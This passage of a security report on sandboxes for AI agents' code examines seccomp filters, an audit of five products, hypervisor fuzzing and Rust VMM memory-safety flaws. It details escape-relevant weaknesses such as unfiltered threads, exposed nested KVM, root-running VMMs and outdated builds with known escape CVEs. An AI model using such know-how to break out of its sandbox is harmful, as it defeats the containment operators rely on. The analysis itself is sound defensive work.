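A fixed list of allowed system calls suits a VMM better than it suits an agent's own programs. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that an agent decides what to run as it goes, so nobody can write its policy in advance. Their sandbox for developers' machines puts the rules it can fix ahead of time in the filter, and sends calls that depend on their arguments, such as network connections, to a supervisor. The supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Trail of Bits calls this kind of supervision inherently insecure, because a program can change the data in memory after the check. Sandlock avoids this problem for network connections by never letting the program's original call go ahead. A VMM doesn't need a supervisor, because it runs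 the same code whatever the agent does in the guest.

Filters also add overhead. In *Seccomp What Can It Do For You*, a 2020 talk, the Docker engineer Cormack observed that most people notice no slowdown and that those who do disable seccomp. In *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (2024), Perot, an engineer on gVisor, describes months of work to make the project's filter faster, because the kernel has to run it for every legitimate call that gVisor makes.

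### Five products on one machine

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed all five products on a single rented server running Ubuntu 24.04 and created each sandbox with default settings. Three of the products use microVMs. E2B runs on Firecracker, Arrakis on Cloud Hypervisor, and microsandbox on libkrun, a lightweight VMM library. The fourth is gVisor. The fifth, Daytona, uses ordinary containers started by runc, as Docker does.

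The audit's threat model comes from sandboxing guidance that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in August 2025. It assumes a single operator running untrusted code on trusted machines. It excludes attacks by one customer on another, leaks through the shared processor and attacks on the management software. The results therefore apply better to a company running its own agents than to a service with thousands of customers. They describe E2B as an operator would install it, and its hosted service may be configured differently.

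To see which system calls each product used, the audit ran two jobs a hundred times each and recorded the calls made by the process that confines the guest. The light job printed a line of text, and the heavy one started Python and loaded two large data libraries.

| Product | Isolation program | Threads with a filter | Calls allowed | Different calls used, light / heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker | 5 of 5 | 55 | 13 / 13 |
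| gVisor | gVisor | 30 of 30 | 84 | 33 / 41 |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 32 of 33 | not counted | 5 / 8 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | 0 of 16 | no filter | 22 / 25 |
| Daytona | runc | 0 of 15 | no filter | 57 / 62 |

In both jobs, Firecracker used 13 of the 55 system calls that its filter allows. The matching count supports the idea that a VMM's needs are stable. The other 42 calls may still be needed, because neither job downloaded anything, saved a snapshot or ran into an error. A tester would have to try all three before shortening the list.

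gVisor's filter allows 84 calls, but the number depends on the configuration. Its process can create network sockets only if the operator turns on host networking, and can open files only with an option called directfs, according to gVisor's security model. The measurements also explain why Perot worried about speed. On the heavy job gVisor made about 1.3 million host calls, against Firecracker's 17,000, because gVisor passes on to the host much of the work that a microVM's own kernel would do.

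Microsandbox and Daytona had no filter. Microsandbox uses microVMs, where a filter applies to the VMM, so an attacker would have to take control of libkrun before being able to try every call in Linux. Daytona uses containers, where a filter applies to the untrusted program itself, so the code that an agent runs can make any system call to the host's kernel from the start. Docker's documentation describes a default profile that refuses any call not on its list, and advises against changing it. Daytona's software starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns the profile off. Even with the profile on, a container could make far more system calls than a VMM under Firecracker's filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 361 calls that a current version of the profile allows unconditionally.

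### The unfiltered thread in Cloud Hypervisor

Tools that inspect a Linux process usually report on its main thread. In Arrakis's Cloud Hypervisor process, that thread had seccomp mode 0, meaning no filter. In earlier runs, Andronchik and Lokhmakov read only this thread and classed Arrakis as unfiltered, like microsandbox. When they read all 33 threads, the other 32 had a filter. This fits Cloud Hypervisor's documentation page *Seccomp filtering*, which describes separate filters for the threads that run the guest's processors, its devices and the management interface, all on by default.

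The auditors moved Arrakis into the group with working filters because the threads that handle the guest's data are filtered. The remaining, unfiltered thread may still be a risk.

Because threads share memory, an attacker who takes over a filtered thread might still get Cloud Hypervisor's unfiltered main thread to make a forbidden call, though this could fail if the main thread does little after start-up. An auditor who wanted a dependable limit would still treat the whole process as able to make any system call until someone filters the main thread or shows that an attacker can't use it.

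The 32 filtered threads include io_uring workers, so the guest's disk traffic evidently goes through the mechanism that Trail of Bits wants blocked. The filter decides whether a thread may submit a batch of operations, but it doesn't run on each operation in the batch. Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't extract the filter from these threads, so they give no count of allowed calls. Cloud Hypervisor is open source, so an auditor could check the rules in its source code, especially what they permit for io_uring.

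### Whether the filter has grown since 2020

Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker's filter allowed 24 system calls and 30 ioctl requests. Six years later, Andronchik and Lokhmakov reported 55 allowed calls, but the two studies counted differently, so the totals can't be compared directly.

The 2020 count lists 24 system calls, with a note that the filter also checks the arguments of each, and lists 30 ioctl requests separately. Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe all 55 of the entries in their count as system calls, and that figure gives no information about arguments. Adding the 24 calls and 30 ioctl requests gives 54, but this total can't be compared with 55 to show that almost nothing has changed, because an ioctl request isn't a system call.

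The counts are also uncertain because each kind of thread has its own filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov extracted the rules from the process and describe them as Firecracker's default filter on every thread, so the 55 may be the main thread's list or a combined one. The 2020 paper presents a single profile. MIT's lecture notes give a third count, 36.

Firecracker has gained snapshots and new devices since 2020, and E2B runs its own build, so some of the growth is probably real. Counting the distinct system calls for each kind of thread in both versions of the public source code, and the ioctl requests separately, would show how much. Those counts would still be a poor measure of risk, because a new call that reads the clock exposes almost no kernel code, while one extra KVM request could expose a great deal.

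### Fourteen probes inside the guest

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted how many of 14 "primitives" an attacker could reach in each product. These are kernel features that past attackers have used to gain privileges or leave a container. Nine are system calls, including bpf, io_uring_setup and userfaultfd. Three are device files, including KVM's, and two are system files that a program shouldn't be able to change. An attacker could reach 5 of the primitives in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in both microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in Arrakis.

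These probes ran inside the sandbox, so they tested the kernel that the sandbox gives its programs. In Daytona that is the host's kernel, and a score of 11 means that an agent's code can reach 11 of these features on the host. In a microVM it is the guest's own kernel. A working bpf call inside an E2B guest shows only that the guest's kernel includes bpf, and the containment claim already assumes that the attacker controls that kernel. gVisor handles the probes in its own process, so its score describes the features it imitates. Microsandbox has the same score as Daytona, but only Daytona's score describes the host.

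Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute E2B's good result to Firecracker's tight seccomp filter, but that filter never runs for calls made inside the guest. They also write that reading only Cloud Hypervisor's main thread would have raised Arrakis's score to 14, but which host threads they read can't change the result of a probe in the guest. In another test, they sent harmless commands to the device files in each sandbox. They took the microVMs' replies as evidence that a guest can reach the host's device drivers, but those files normally belong to drivers in the guest's kernel.

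One of the 14 probes does concern the host. Arrakis's guest had a working KVM device. In a follow-up test, three read-only requests to it succeeded, and the results showed, among other things, that it could run virtual machines with up to six processors. KVM can work inside a guest only if the host exposes the processor's virtualization features to it, so Arrakis had nested virtualization on by default. Andronchik and Lokhmakov stress that an ordinary user in the guest could open the device, but its file permissions make no difference against an attacker with root in the guest. More important, the guest can reach the host's nested KVM code, where Januscape lay.

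To score a VMM properly, an auditor would check which of the nine system calls its own filter allows. For E2B, that means looking for them among the 55 allowed calls. The result would show what an attacker could try after taking over Firecracker.

Probing from inside does work well for finding out what a guest can learn about the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared 28 pieces of system information in each sandbox with the host's real values. E2B and microsandbox revealed none. Arrakis revealed the processor model, gVisor revealed the amount of memory and the machine name, and Daytona revealed ten items, including disk serial numbers.

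### Protection around the filter

Andronchik and Lokhmakov then examined seven Linux protections on each product's host process, of which seccomp is one. The others are:

- AppArmor and SELinux, two systems of compulsory rules on what a program may access;
- user namespaces, which can make root inside a process an ordinary user outside it;
- dropped capabilities, which take away parts of root's power;
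- a flag that stops a process from gaining privileges by starting another program;
- a limit on the number of processes.

gVisor had four of the seven on by default. E2B had the seccomp filter and the flag, Arrakis had the filter alone, and microsandbox had none. Daytona had one, an empty set of capabilities on the container's first process, and privileged mode can restore the capabilities to the programs that start later. These totals aren't a ranking, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out. For gVisor and containers the protections are a large part of the isolation itself, whereas a microVM has them in addition to the processor's separation of memory.

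The most worrying result for the microVMs is that the VMM processes of E2B, microsandbox and Arrakis all ran on the host with root's full set of capabilities. Firecracker's design assumes that the jailer has switched the VMM to an unprivileged user, but in this installation of E2B that had not happened or had not lasted. An attacker who took over this Firecracker process would still be restricted by the filter but would pass most of the kernel's permission checks. For example, if the filter lets a thread open files, root can open any file visible to the process. The filter is meant to work together with the unprivileged user, and an audit of the filter alone would have missed that the VMM was running as root.

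In theory, operators can close most of these gaps. Of the 35 combinations of product and protection, 8 were on by default, 16 looked possible to add by changing how the product starts, and 6 would need changes to its source code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't test the other 5, all SELinux, because the server used AppArmor. They identified the 16 possible additions from the products' code and configuration but didn't try them. User namespaces are the most doubtful of these, since a VMM may lose access to KVM inside one. Daytona accounts for 5 of the 6 that need source code changes, and 4 of those 5 result from its use of privileged mode.

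An operator should also check whether the VMM is up to date, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that two of the microVM products had stayed on old versions for more than a year.

### What a filter can't restrict

A guest can attack the host's kernel without compromising the VMM, through system calls that the VMM makes on the guest's behalf. The filter doesn't stop such an attack, because it allows those calls. The documentation of urunc, a program that runs containers inside small virtual machines, assumes instead that an attacker must compromise the VMM before attacking the host.

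A vCPU thread calls KVM_RUN to run the guest, and the filter checks the call once, at the start. Within that one call, the kernel can run the guest and handle many of its exits without returning to the VMM. The guest can change its page tables, access missing pages and trigger timers, and KVM handles each of these in the host's kernel using values the guest chose. Firecracker's total of 17,000 host calls for the heavy job is therefore a poor guide to how much work the host's kernel did.

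The same goes for the packets that the VMM writes to the TAP device. Some hosts also use vhost, a part of the kernel that reads a guest's virtio queues directly so that data needn't pass through the VMM. After the VMM sets this up with a few ioctl requests, the guest's traffic reaches kernel code without any system call that a filter could check. The gVisor developers cite vhost as an example in their warning about complicated host code.

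Flaws can also lie in calls that almost every program needs. Cormack's example is CVE-2018-17182, which Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero found in the way Linux handled missing memory pages. An attacker needed only clone and mmap, which obtains memory. No container can do without these calls, so Cormack concluded that seccomp could not protect against the flaw. A VMM might do better, because its filter could perhaps refuse clone if the VMM starts all its threads before loading the filter.

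In the earlier calculation, K was the event that an attacker who has captured the VMM can exploit a kernel flaw through the permitted calls, and G the event that the guest exploits one directly. A tighter filter lowers the probability of K but does not change that of G. For Arrakis, this suggests turning off nested virtualization before tightening the filter. Halving Cloud Hypervisor's list of allowed calls would remove none of the nested KVM code that a hostile guest can run, while turning off nested virtualization would remove most of it with no change to the filter.

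## Fuzzing the code between guest and host

A seccomp filter can't keep a guest away from KVM or the VMM's device code, so researchers fuzz that code with generated guest behaviour to find flaws. Since 2021 their tools have found well over a hundred bugs in hypervisors, their term for KVM and the VMM together. Most of the bugs were in QEMU and other large products rather than in the small VMMs that run AI agents.

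### What a guest can send

A hypervisor takes input from its guests through several channels. Bulekov, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Morphuzz*, describe three that lead to emulated devices:

- Port I/O uses special processor instructions to send one to four bytes to one of about 65,000 numbered ports. Slow devices such as serial ports use it.
- Memory-mapped I/O reserves some of the guest's memory addresses for device registers, such as the one that a network driver writes to when a packet is ready.
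- Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read the guest's memory by itself. The guest only gives the device an address. The data there may contain further addresses, as in a virtio queue, whose entries point to buffers elsewhere.

A guest can also make hypercalls, which are requests to the hypervisor, much as a program makes system calls to a kernel. *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025) treats hypercalls as another entry point for fuzzing. An attacker who has taken control of the VMM can also send the ioctl requests that control KVM. Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for operating system kernels, tests those requests from the host by generating sequences of system calls.

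DMA is the hardest channel to fuzz. A device may read a few dozen bytes from gigabytes of guest memory, so random writes rarely land where it reads, and those that do almost never form a valid queue. The guest can also change data while the device is processing it. If the device's code reads a length, checks it, and then reads it again before using it, the guest can put in a larger number between the two reads. A fuzzer can expose this bug, called a double fetch, only by supplying different data for each read.

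### One round of fuzzing

Most of the newer hypervisor fuzzers repeat a cycle like this one:

1. Restore a snapshot of the virtual machine, taken after the guest had booted and set up its devices.
2. Generate a sequence of guest actions, such as writing a queue entry to memory and then notifying the disk.
3. Run the sequence and record which parts of the host's code it executes.
4. If it reached new code, keep it and try altered copies of it in later rounds.
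5. Check whether the host's code crashed or broke a rule, and if so save the sequence so that a developer can repeat it.

The snapshot matters because a hypervisor's state depends on what the guest did before. If one input switches off the virtual disk, every later input to that disk is wasted, and a crash after a million inputs may depend on any of them. Restoring a whole machine could be slow, but KVM records which memory pages have changed. *Nyx-Net* (2021) describes how a fuzzer can use that record to reset the machine by copying back only the changed pages and overwriting the state of the devices.

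Coverage is the record of executed code. Testers can get it by compiling extra instructions into the target, which Linux supports for its own kernel. They can also use a tracing feature in Intel processors, which works even without the target's source code. A coverage-guided fuzzer uses coverage to choose its next inputs, and a blind fuzzer doesn't.

A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss many memory errors. If a device's code writes just past the end of a buffer, the write may land on other valid memory and the code may keep running. Sanitizers are checks that the compiler adds to catch such errors. In the Linux kernel, KASAN reports accesses outside an object or after the kernel has freed it, and UBSAN reports operations whose result the C language leaves undefined, such as indexing past the end of an array.

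### From random writes to whole-machine snapshots

Hyper-Cube, from 2020, was a blind fuzzer that booted a tiny operating system in the guest and sent random device requests at great speed. According to *V-Shuttle*, a paper on a later fuzzer, this speed let Hyper-Cube beat VDF, an older coverage-guided tool. To test DMA, Hyper-Cube filled a small scratch buffer with random data and wrote the buffer's address to every register it could find. Bulekov and colleagues found that this could trigger only the simplest transfers.

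*Nyx* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) added coverage guidance and fast snapshots. It ran the target hypervisor inside a custom hypervisor that could survive the target's crashes, trace its code and reload the whole machine thousands of times a second. For complex devices, testers could also specify sensible request sequences, so that the fuzzer did not waste time trying to use freed resources. Nyx sent fewer inputs per second than Hyper-Cube and took a few minutes longer to cover simple devices, but it did much better on complex ones. It found 44 new bugs in hypervisors that other fuzzers had already tested, and its developers requested 22 CVEs.

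Writing a specification took days for some devices, and the fuzzer couldn't find bugs the specification didn't cover. Morphuzz needs no specification. The testers modify the hypervisor so that, whenever a device is about to read guest memory, the fuzzer fills that spot with its own data, and it no longer has to guess where a queue should be. Bulekov and colleagues tried it on 33 devices in QEMU and bhyve, the FreeBSD operating system's hypervisor. It found all 44 of Nyx's bugs and 66 more. QEMU's developers adopted it, and it runs continuously on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software.

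The modification needs source code, which rules out products such as Microsoft's Hyper-V. *HYPERPILL* (Bulekov, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a fuzzer that doesn't need it. Every hypervisor on an Intel machine has to describe its guests to the processor in a format that Intel defines, including the tables that map the guest's memory. The fuzzer takes a snapshot of the entire host, including the kernel, at the moment a guest stops, and continues running it in a software emulation of the processor. It uses the tables to identify which memory belongs to the guest, and supplies the data whenever the host's code reads from that memory. No guest code runs, because each time the hypervisor tries to resume the guest, the fuzzer reports that the guest has stopped again for a new reason.

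HyperPill's emulation is slow, averaging about 33 inputs a second, compared with 203 for ViDeZZo, a fuzzer that skips resets. HyperPill still covered more code than ViDeZZo and Morphuzz in 10 of 12 QEMU devices. In 24-hour runs, it found 26 new bugs: 11 in QEMU, 9 in Hyper-V and 6 in Apple's virtualization framework for macOS.

Few of these findings are escapes. Ten of the 26 are listed as aborts or denials of service, which let a guest stop something on the host but not control it. Most of the others are memory errors, which an attacker might be able to develop into an escape. Still, five of the six macOS bugs were in virtio devices, including a disk and a network card, the same kinds of device that Firecracker offers. Firecracker's versions are separate code in Rust, so they don't share these bugs, but simple devices can evidently still contain mistakes. Bulekov and colleagues list Firecracker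 in a comparison of hypervisor designs but did not fuzz it.

HyperPill also leaves out the code that decodes a guest's instructions and walks its page tables. KVM does much of this work inside the host's kernel. More recent fuzzers test the virtual processor, the part of a hypervisor that imitates processor behaviour for the guest. *HyperMirage* (Andreas, Specht and Momeu, 2026), for example, changes the virtual processor's state directly instead of setting up each case by hand.

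### Fuzzing nested virtualization

The processor keeps the settings of each virtual machine in a control structure in memory. When a guest runs a virtual machine of its own, it writes such a structure too. KVM checks the guest's structure and merges it into one that KVM controls, and the processor uses only the merged structure. For safety, KVM has to repeat in software the checks the processor would have made. If KVM omits a check, a setting chosen by a hostile guest can reach the real processor, or KVM can rely on a wrong assumption about what the processor will do.

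On Intel machines the structure has about 8,000 bits in 165 fields, many of which constrain one another. Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa (2025), in *NecoFuzz*, generated 10,000 random structures and found that they differed from their nearest valid versions by 493 bits on average. KVM rejects structures like that at its first checks, so a fuzzer that sends them learns little. NecoFuzz handles this as follows:

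1. Fill a structure with random data.
2. Correct each field to a valid value, with rules adapted from Bochs, an open-source processor emulator.
3. Compare the rules against a physical processor, because Intel's manual is incomplete and the processor silently corrects some values.
4. Flip one to eight bits in each of a few fields, typically one to three, which leaves a structure that is almost valid.
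5. Start a nested virtual machine with it and run instructions that force KVM to step in.

The fuzzer also varies which processor features the virtual machine has. After 48 hours on Linux 6.5, it had run 84.7% of the lines in KVM's main nested-virtualization file for Intel processors and 74.2% of the much shorter one for AMD. Syzkaller reached 61.4% for Intel. It reached only 7.0% for AMD because nobody had written the special code it needs there.

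The gain over ordinary tests was smaller. KVM's hand-written unit tests covered 72.0% of the Intel file in about twenty minutes, and another set of fixed tests covered 73.4% of the AMD file. Ishii and colleagues argue that fixed tests run each line with only a few values, whereas a flaw may appear only with an unusual one. Their results support this, since NecoFuzz found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, two in KVM, three in Xen and one in VirtualBox. One of the KVM flaws made the kernel write past the end of an array. It appeared only when nested virtualization was on and the processor's support for second-stage memory tables was off, so testing only the default settings would have missed it.

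Coverage guidance helped Nyx a lot but made no useful difference to NecoFuzz, which reached 84.7% on Intel without it and 81.7% with it. This is probably because the correction step turned many slightly different inputs into the same one.

The high percentages are for only the two files that Ishii and colleagues measured. The researchers left out KVM's general memory-management code because ordinary guests also use it, which would have made its coverage hard to interpret. Januscape was in that code. NecoFuzz ran some of it, since the second KVM bug it found involved page tables, but how much is unknown. The test guest had one virtual processor and received no interrupts at awkward moments, so the campaign was unlikely to find flaws that depend on two things happening at once.

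### Who fuzzes the sandboxes' engines

Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched the public repositories of the programs that confine guests in their five products, and of Linux itself, for fuzzing. This is what they found as of 21 May 2026:

| Program | Fuzzing in public | Runs continuously |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | syzkaller, and a library for fuzzing seccomp filters | Yes, with a public dashboard |
| Linux kernel | syzkaller, with several sanitizers | Yes, with a public dashboard |
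| Cloud Hypervisor | 18 targets, including disk, network and instruction emulation | No, its checks compile the targets but don't run them |
| runc | 2 targets for small pieces of input handling | Only through OSS-Fuzz |
| Firecracker | None, but a build option helps outside fuzzers | No |
| libkrun | None | No |

None of the three microVM engines has a continuous public fuzzer. Fuzzing of the Linux kernel partly makes up for this, since all three rely on KVM. But a fuzzer can run on the kernel for years and barely cover some parts of it, as syzkaller's 7.0% coverage on AMD shows.

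Firecracker has a build option that removes sources of randomness, such as the starting numbers of network connections, so that an outside fuzzer gets the same result each time. This suggests somebody fuzzes Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think Amazon probably does so internally, and an empty repository is no evidence against it. But operators can't rely on unpublished results, because they can't tell which devices, settings and versions the fuzzing covered.

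Cloud Hypervisor shows why compiling a fuzz target isn't enough, since compilation checks that the target still fits the code but doesn't test the code with any inputs. In May 2026 the project disclosed CVE-2026-45782, a serious flaw in its virtual disk. A reporter from the Qubes OS security team had found it by manual review, although one of the 18 targets already covered disks. Running that target regularly might have found the flaw first, but a flaw in asynchronous disk operations can depend on timing that a simple fuzz target doesn't reproduce.

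Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced how people had found five recent vulnerabilities, two in Cloud Hypervisor and three in gVisor. The vulnerabilities came from internal reviews, academic researchers and the Qubes audit, and no public record credits a fuzzer with any of them. But gVisor's developers usually fix a bug months before it gets a CVE number, and many of the bugs that syzkaller finds may never get one. A list of CVEs therefore leaves out most of the bugs that a good fuzzer has already removed, so these cases don't show that fuzzing gVisor is useless.

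### What a clean run supports

Suppose a team fuzzes a VMM and finds nothing. Let p be the chance that a single generated input triggers a flaw that the fuzzer can detect. If the N inputs are independent and come from the same generator, the chance that none of them triggers a flaw is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N.

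If p were any larger, the run would have found something more than 95% of the time.

At HyperPill's average speed of 33 inputs a second, a day of fuzzing gives about 2.85 million inputs. If none of them finds a fault, the upper bound on p, the chance that a single input finds one, is about 1 in 950,000. The fuzzer gets through 950,000 inputs in eight hours, so a clean day is consistent with a flaw that the same fuzzer would find in eight more hours, on average.

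Whatever the fuzzer's speed, a run that finds nothing rules out, with 95% confidence, only flaws that the same fuzzer would find on average in less than a third of the run's length. A year without findings therefore rules out flaws that it would find in less than four months on average. A flaw that takes a year to find on average would have a 37% chance of going undetected in that year.

A second estimate gives the chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour. It is about n1 / N, where N is the number of inputs run so far and n1 is the number of behaviours that exactly one of them has produced. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate, and ecologists use it to judge how many species they haven't yet seen. Marcel Böhme, who studies software testing, applied it to fuzzing by treating each behaviour of a program as a species. He uses the term "residual risk" for the chance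 that a fuzzer would still find an error after an error-free run.

Continuing the invented example, suppose that after the clean day 57 branches of the VMM's code had each run for exactly one input. The estimated chance that the next input reaches something new is then 57 in 2.85 million, or 1 in 50,000, so the fuzzer should do so about every 25 minutes. A crash would count as new behaviour, so the chance of a crash on the next input should be no higher than 1 in 50,000. This is a much weaker limit on crashes than 3/N, but it is more useful for deciding when to stop, because a fuzzer that still finds new code every 25 minutes has not finished.

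Both formulas assume that the generator's chance of producing any given input stays fixed. Snapshots help because each input starts from the same machine state. But a coverage-guided fuzzer changes those chances as it runs, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme's later work describes this as a real difficulty for estimating residual risk. For such a fuzzer, 3/N is only a rough guide.

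### Attackers who draw different inputs

A more serious weakness is that p measures only how likely one input generator is to trigger a flaw. If a flaw appears only when a 32-bit field holds one particular value, a fuzzer that picks the field at random 33 times a second would need about four years, on average, to hit it. An attacker who reads the source code can send that value on the first attempt. Some fuzzers, including HyperPill for hypercalls, narrow this gap by tracking which numbers the program compares with its input, but an attacker can also understand what the code is for.

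Morphuzz had fuzzed QEMU's virtio-scsi disk controller on OSS-Fuzz since 2020. HyperPill then tested an April 2023 version and found a heap overflow in that controller within a day. Triggering the overflow took 12 reads from guest memory and 278 bytes of data. Morphuzz works with larger blocks of memory and would have had to fill several thousand bytes, most of which the device ignores. If the flaw was there throughout, about three years of fuzzing had missed it, and the 3/N bound would have put the average time to find it at a year or more. That estimate was roughly right for Morphuzz, but HyperPill found the flaw several hundred times faster than the bound implied.

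The estimate based on new behaviours has the same weakness, because a fuzzer that has stopped finding new code may only have reached the limit of how it generates inputs. Morphuzz covered 24% of QEMU's virtual graphics card in a day, and HyperPill covered 46% with the same settings.

KernelGPT, a project cited by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, used GPT-4 to write 532 new system call descriptions for syzkaller. The extended fuzzer found 24 previously unknown bugs in a Linux kernel that syzkaller was already testing around the clock. Language models can also look for flaws by reading code, and an agent that does so doesn't depend on the inputs a fuzzer is likely to generate.

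A clean fuzzing run is good evidence that an attacker who used the same tool in the same way for a similar time would also find nothing. Many attackers would start like that because the tools are free. Developers who run them first remove the flaws that are easiest to find.

### Flaws that cause no crash

Ishii and colleagues tried to reproduce known flaws in nested virtualization, and for some of them neither the sanitizers nor the kernel's logs showed anything. They suggest that such flaws need special checks, such as one that detects when a guest has gained a privilege that belongs to the host.

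The five vulnerabilities that Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced suggest that this gap is large. Only the Cloud Hypervisor disk flaw was a memory error. The other Cloud Hypervisor flaw let a guest misuse a disk image format to access host files. Of the three gVisor flaws, one was a mistake in handling file privileges, and the other two came from weak random numbers that let outsiders learn about the system. In all four cases the program ran as written without crashing, so a sanitizer had nothing to detect. Five cases are too few for a percentage, and the sample favours flaws that fuzzers miss, but the containment claim covers leaks of host files as much as memory errors.

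To catch a silent leak, a tester might place a secret marker in a host file and have the fuzzer report whenever the marker appears in guest memory. This detects leaks of only the marked secret. A finding of no escape therefore depends on what the team would have counted as one. In most of the campaigns described here, that was a crash, a failed check or a sanitizer warning.

### Old versions in service

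Fuzzing results apply to the version tested, and operators often run another. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that E2B's default configuration for self-hosting had kept the same Firecracker build for 399 days. That build lacked a fix, released by Firecracker 44 days earlier, for CVE-2026-5747, a memory error they class as a potential escape. E2B had published two newer builds that month, but its default didn't use them, and the stated purpose of the latest was to repair a fault in saving and restoring microVMs. The researchers couldn't determine which version E2B's hosted service ran.

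Arrakis had kept Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 for at least 471 days, while the Cloud Hypervisor project published 12 newer releases. Two of those fixed serious flaws, the misuse of disk images and the disk memory error. The version number was hard-coded in an installation script, and nothing updated it automatically.

Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor both released their fixes on the day they announced the flaws. The delay came from the sandbox products, which failed to pick up the fixes. Microsandbox, by contrast, updated libkrun every one to three months, and gVisor's users get fixes through its regular releases, often long before the flaw becomes public.

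If Cloud Hypervisor began running all 18 of its fuzz targets, fixing the bugs they found would make the newest version safer, but Arrakis's users wouldn't benefit until the script changed. The published fixes could even put them at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaws. An attacker doesn't need to fuzz version 44.0, because the release notes already list two flaws that work against it.

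## Memory errors in virtual machine monitors written in Rust

Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are written in Rust, but both have had memory errors. E2B ran an outdated version of Firecracker that lacked the fix for CVE-2026-5747, which Firecracker's developers disclosed in April 2026. Arrakis ran an outdated version of Cloud Hypervisor that lacked the fix for CVE-2026-45782, which Cloud Hypervisor's developers disclosed in May. A third flaw, CVE-2026-1386, which Firecracker's developers disclosed in January, was a mistake in how the jailer handles files. People outside the two projects reported all three flaws.

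### How Rust code can still corrupt memory

Rust gives each piece of memory one owner, usually a variable, and frees the memory when the owner goes away. Other code can borrow the memory, but the compiler rejects a program in which a borrow could outlast the owner, or in which one part could change memory while another is reading it. When a program looks up an item in an array, it first checks that the position is in range and stops with an error, called a panic, if it isn't. These rules and checks prevent most uses of freed memory and most writes past the end of a buffer.

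A VMM needs to do things these rules don't cover. It shares memory with the guest, which can change any byte at any time. It also passes addresses to the host's kernel, which reads from or writes to them, and the compiler can't know how long the kernel will use them. Code for these jobs relies on raw pointers, which are plain addresses with no owner. In *Kani*, a paper on a tool that checks Rust code, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) point out that the compiler still checks borrows and types inside "unsafe" sections. The programmer has to ensure everything else, such as that a pointer still refers to live memory.

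The mistake that causes a memory error may be outside the unsafe block. Suppose a VMM checks the length of a queue when a device starts, then accesses the queue through a raw pointer without checking again, to save time. If safe code elsewhere lets the guest change the length later, the VMM can read or write past the end of the queue. A reviewer who looked only at the unsafe blocks could miss this.

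### Firecracker's PCI transport

A guest has to give each virtual device the location and length of its queues. The code that handles this is called a virtio transport. Firecracker's default transport uses memory-mapped registers, and newer versions also offer one that imitates PCI, the standard computers use to connect expansion cards.

AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in the PCI transport of Firecracker versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0. A guest user with root could change the registers that describe a device's queues after the device had started. This could crash the VMM or possibly let the attacker run code on the host, though running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. AWS credited Anthropic with the report but did not say whether a person or a model had found the flaw.

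The flaw broke the premise that Rust rules out most memory errors in the VMM, at least for this part of Firecracker. The need for a custom kernel offers little reassurance, because the containment claim already assumes that the attacker controls the guest's kernel. A root user in the guest can often load new code into the running kernel, unless the operator built the kernel to refuse it. The condition would be harder to meet if AWS meant a kernel that only the operator can supply.

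The seccomp filter could not have stopped the write, which happened inside Firecracker's own memory and needed no system call. It would only have limited what an attacker could do after taking control of the process. That limit would have mattered a lot in the E2B installation that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, because the process ran as root.

One of Firecracker's two 2026 flaws was in the VMM and the other was in the jailer. A stricter seccomp filter would have prevented neither. Andronchik and Lokhmakov mistakenly place both flaws in the part of the kernel that the filter still allows Firecracker to reach.

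A fuzzer could have found the PCI flaw by writing to device registers in any order, as Morphuzz does with QEMU. It would have had to run Firecracker with the PCI option on and start the device correctly before changing its registers. Random inputs seldom get that far, but the fuzzer could begin each run from a snapshot taken just after the device starts. A fuzzer that set up the device once and then varied only the queue entries would not have found the flaw.

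The PCI transport is off by default, and AWS recommended that operators who had turned it on turn it off as a temporary measure, although this reduces speed somewhat. E2B's self-hosted default is based on version 1.14.1, which is in the affected range, but the installation is exposed only if E2B starts Firecracker with PCI on.

### Cloud Hypervisor's asynchronous disk

When a guest reads from its virtual disk, the VMM passes the request to the host's kernel. The VMM's thread waits for the result if the I/O is synchronous, but continues running if it is asynchronous. The kernel reports when each asynchronous request is finished, and may finish them out of order. Some requests need a bounce buffer, which temporarily holds data moving between the disk and the guest. The VMM must not free this buffer until the kernel has finished with it.

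*CVE-2026-45782* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how Cloud Hypervisor could free a buffer too early. It tracked pending requests by a number taken from the guest's queue, and a guest could use the same number for two requests at once. If the second finished first, Cloud Hypervisor freed the buffer that the kernel was still using for the first. All versions from 21.0 until the fix in 51.2 had this flaw when asynchronous disk access was on, which it was by default. According to Cloud Hypervisor's security advisory, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov quote, an attacker could develop the flaw into a full escape.

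The compiler could not have caught this, because it does not know that the kernel still holds the buffer's address. Demi Marie Obenour of the Qubes OS security team, who reported the flaw after a manual review, called the asynchronous code "far too subtle". Obenour (2026), in *[PATCH] tools*, a change to the Spectrum operating system, switched its disks to synchronous access. Even the top-level functions of the asynchronous code are unsafe, so a mistake in the disk device can corrupt memory. Safe Rust can trigger undefined behaviour in the synchronous code too, but Obenour considers that code easier to reason about and prefers it wherever speed is not a concern.

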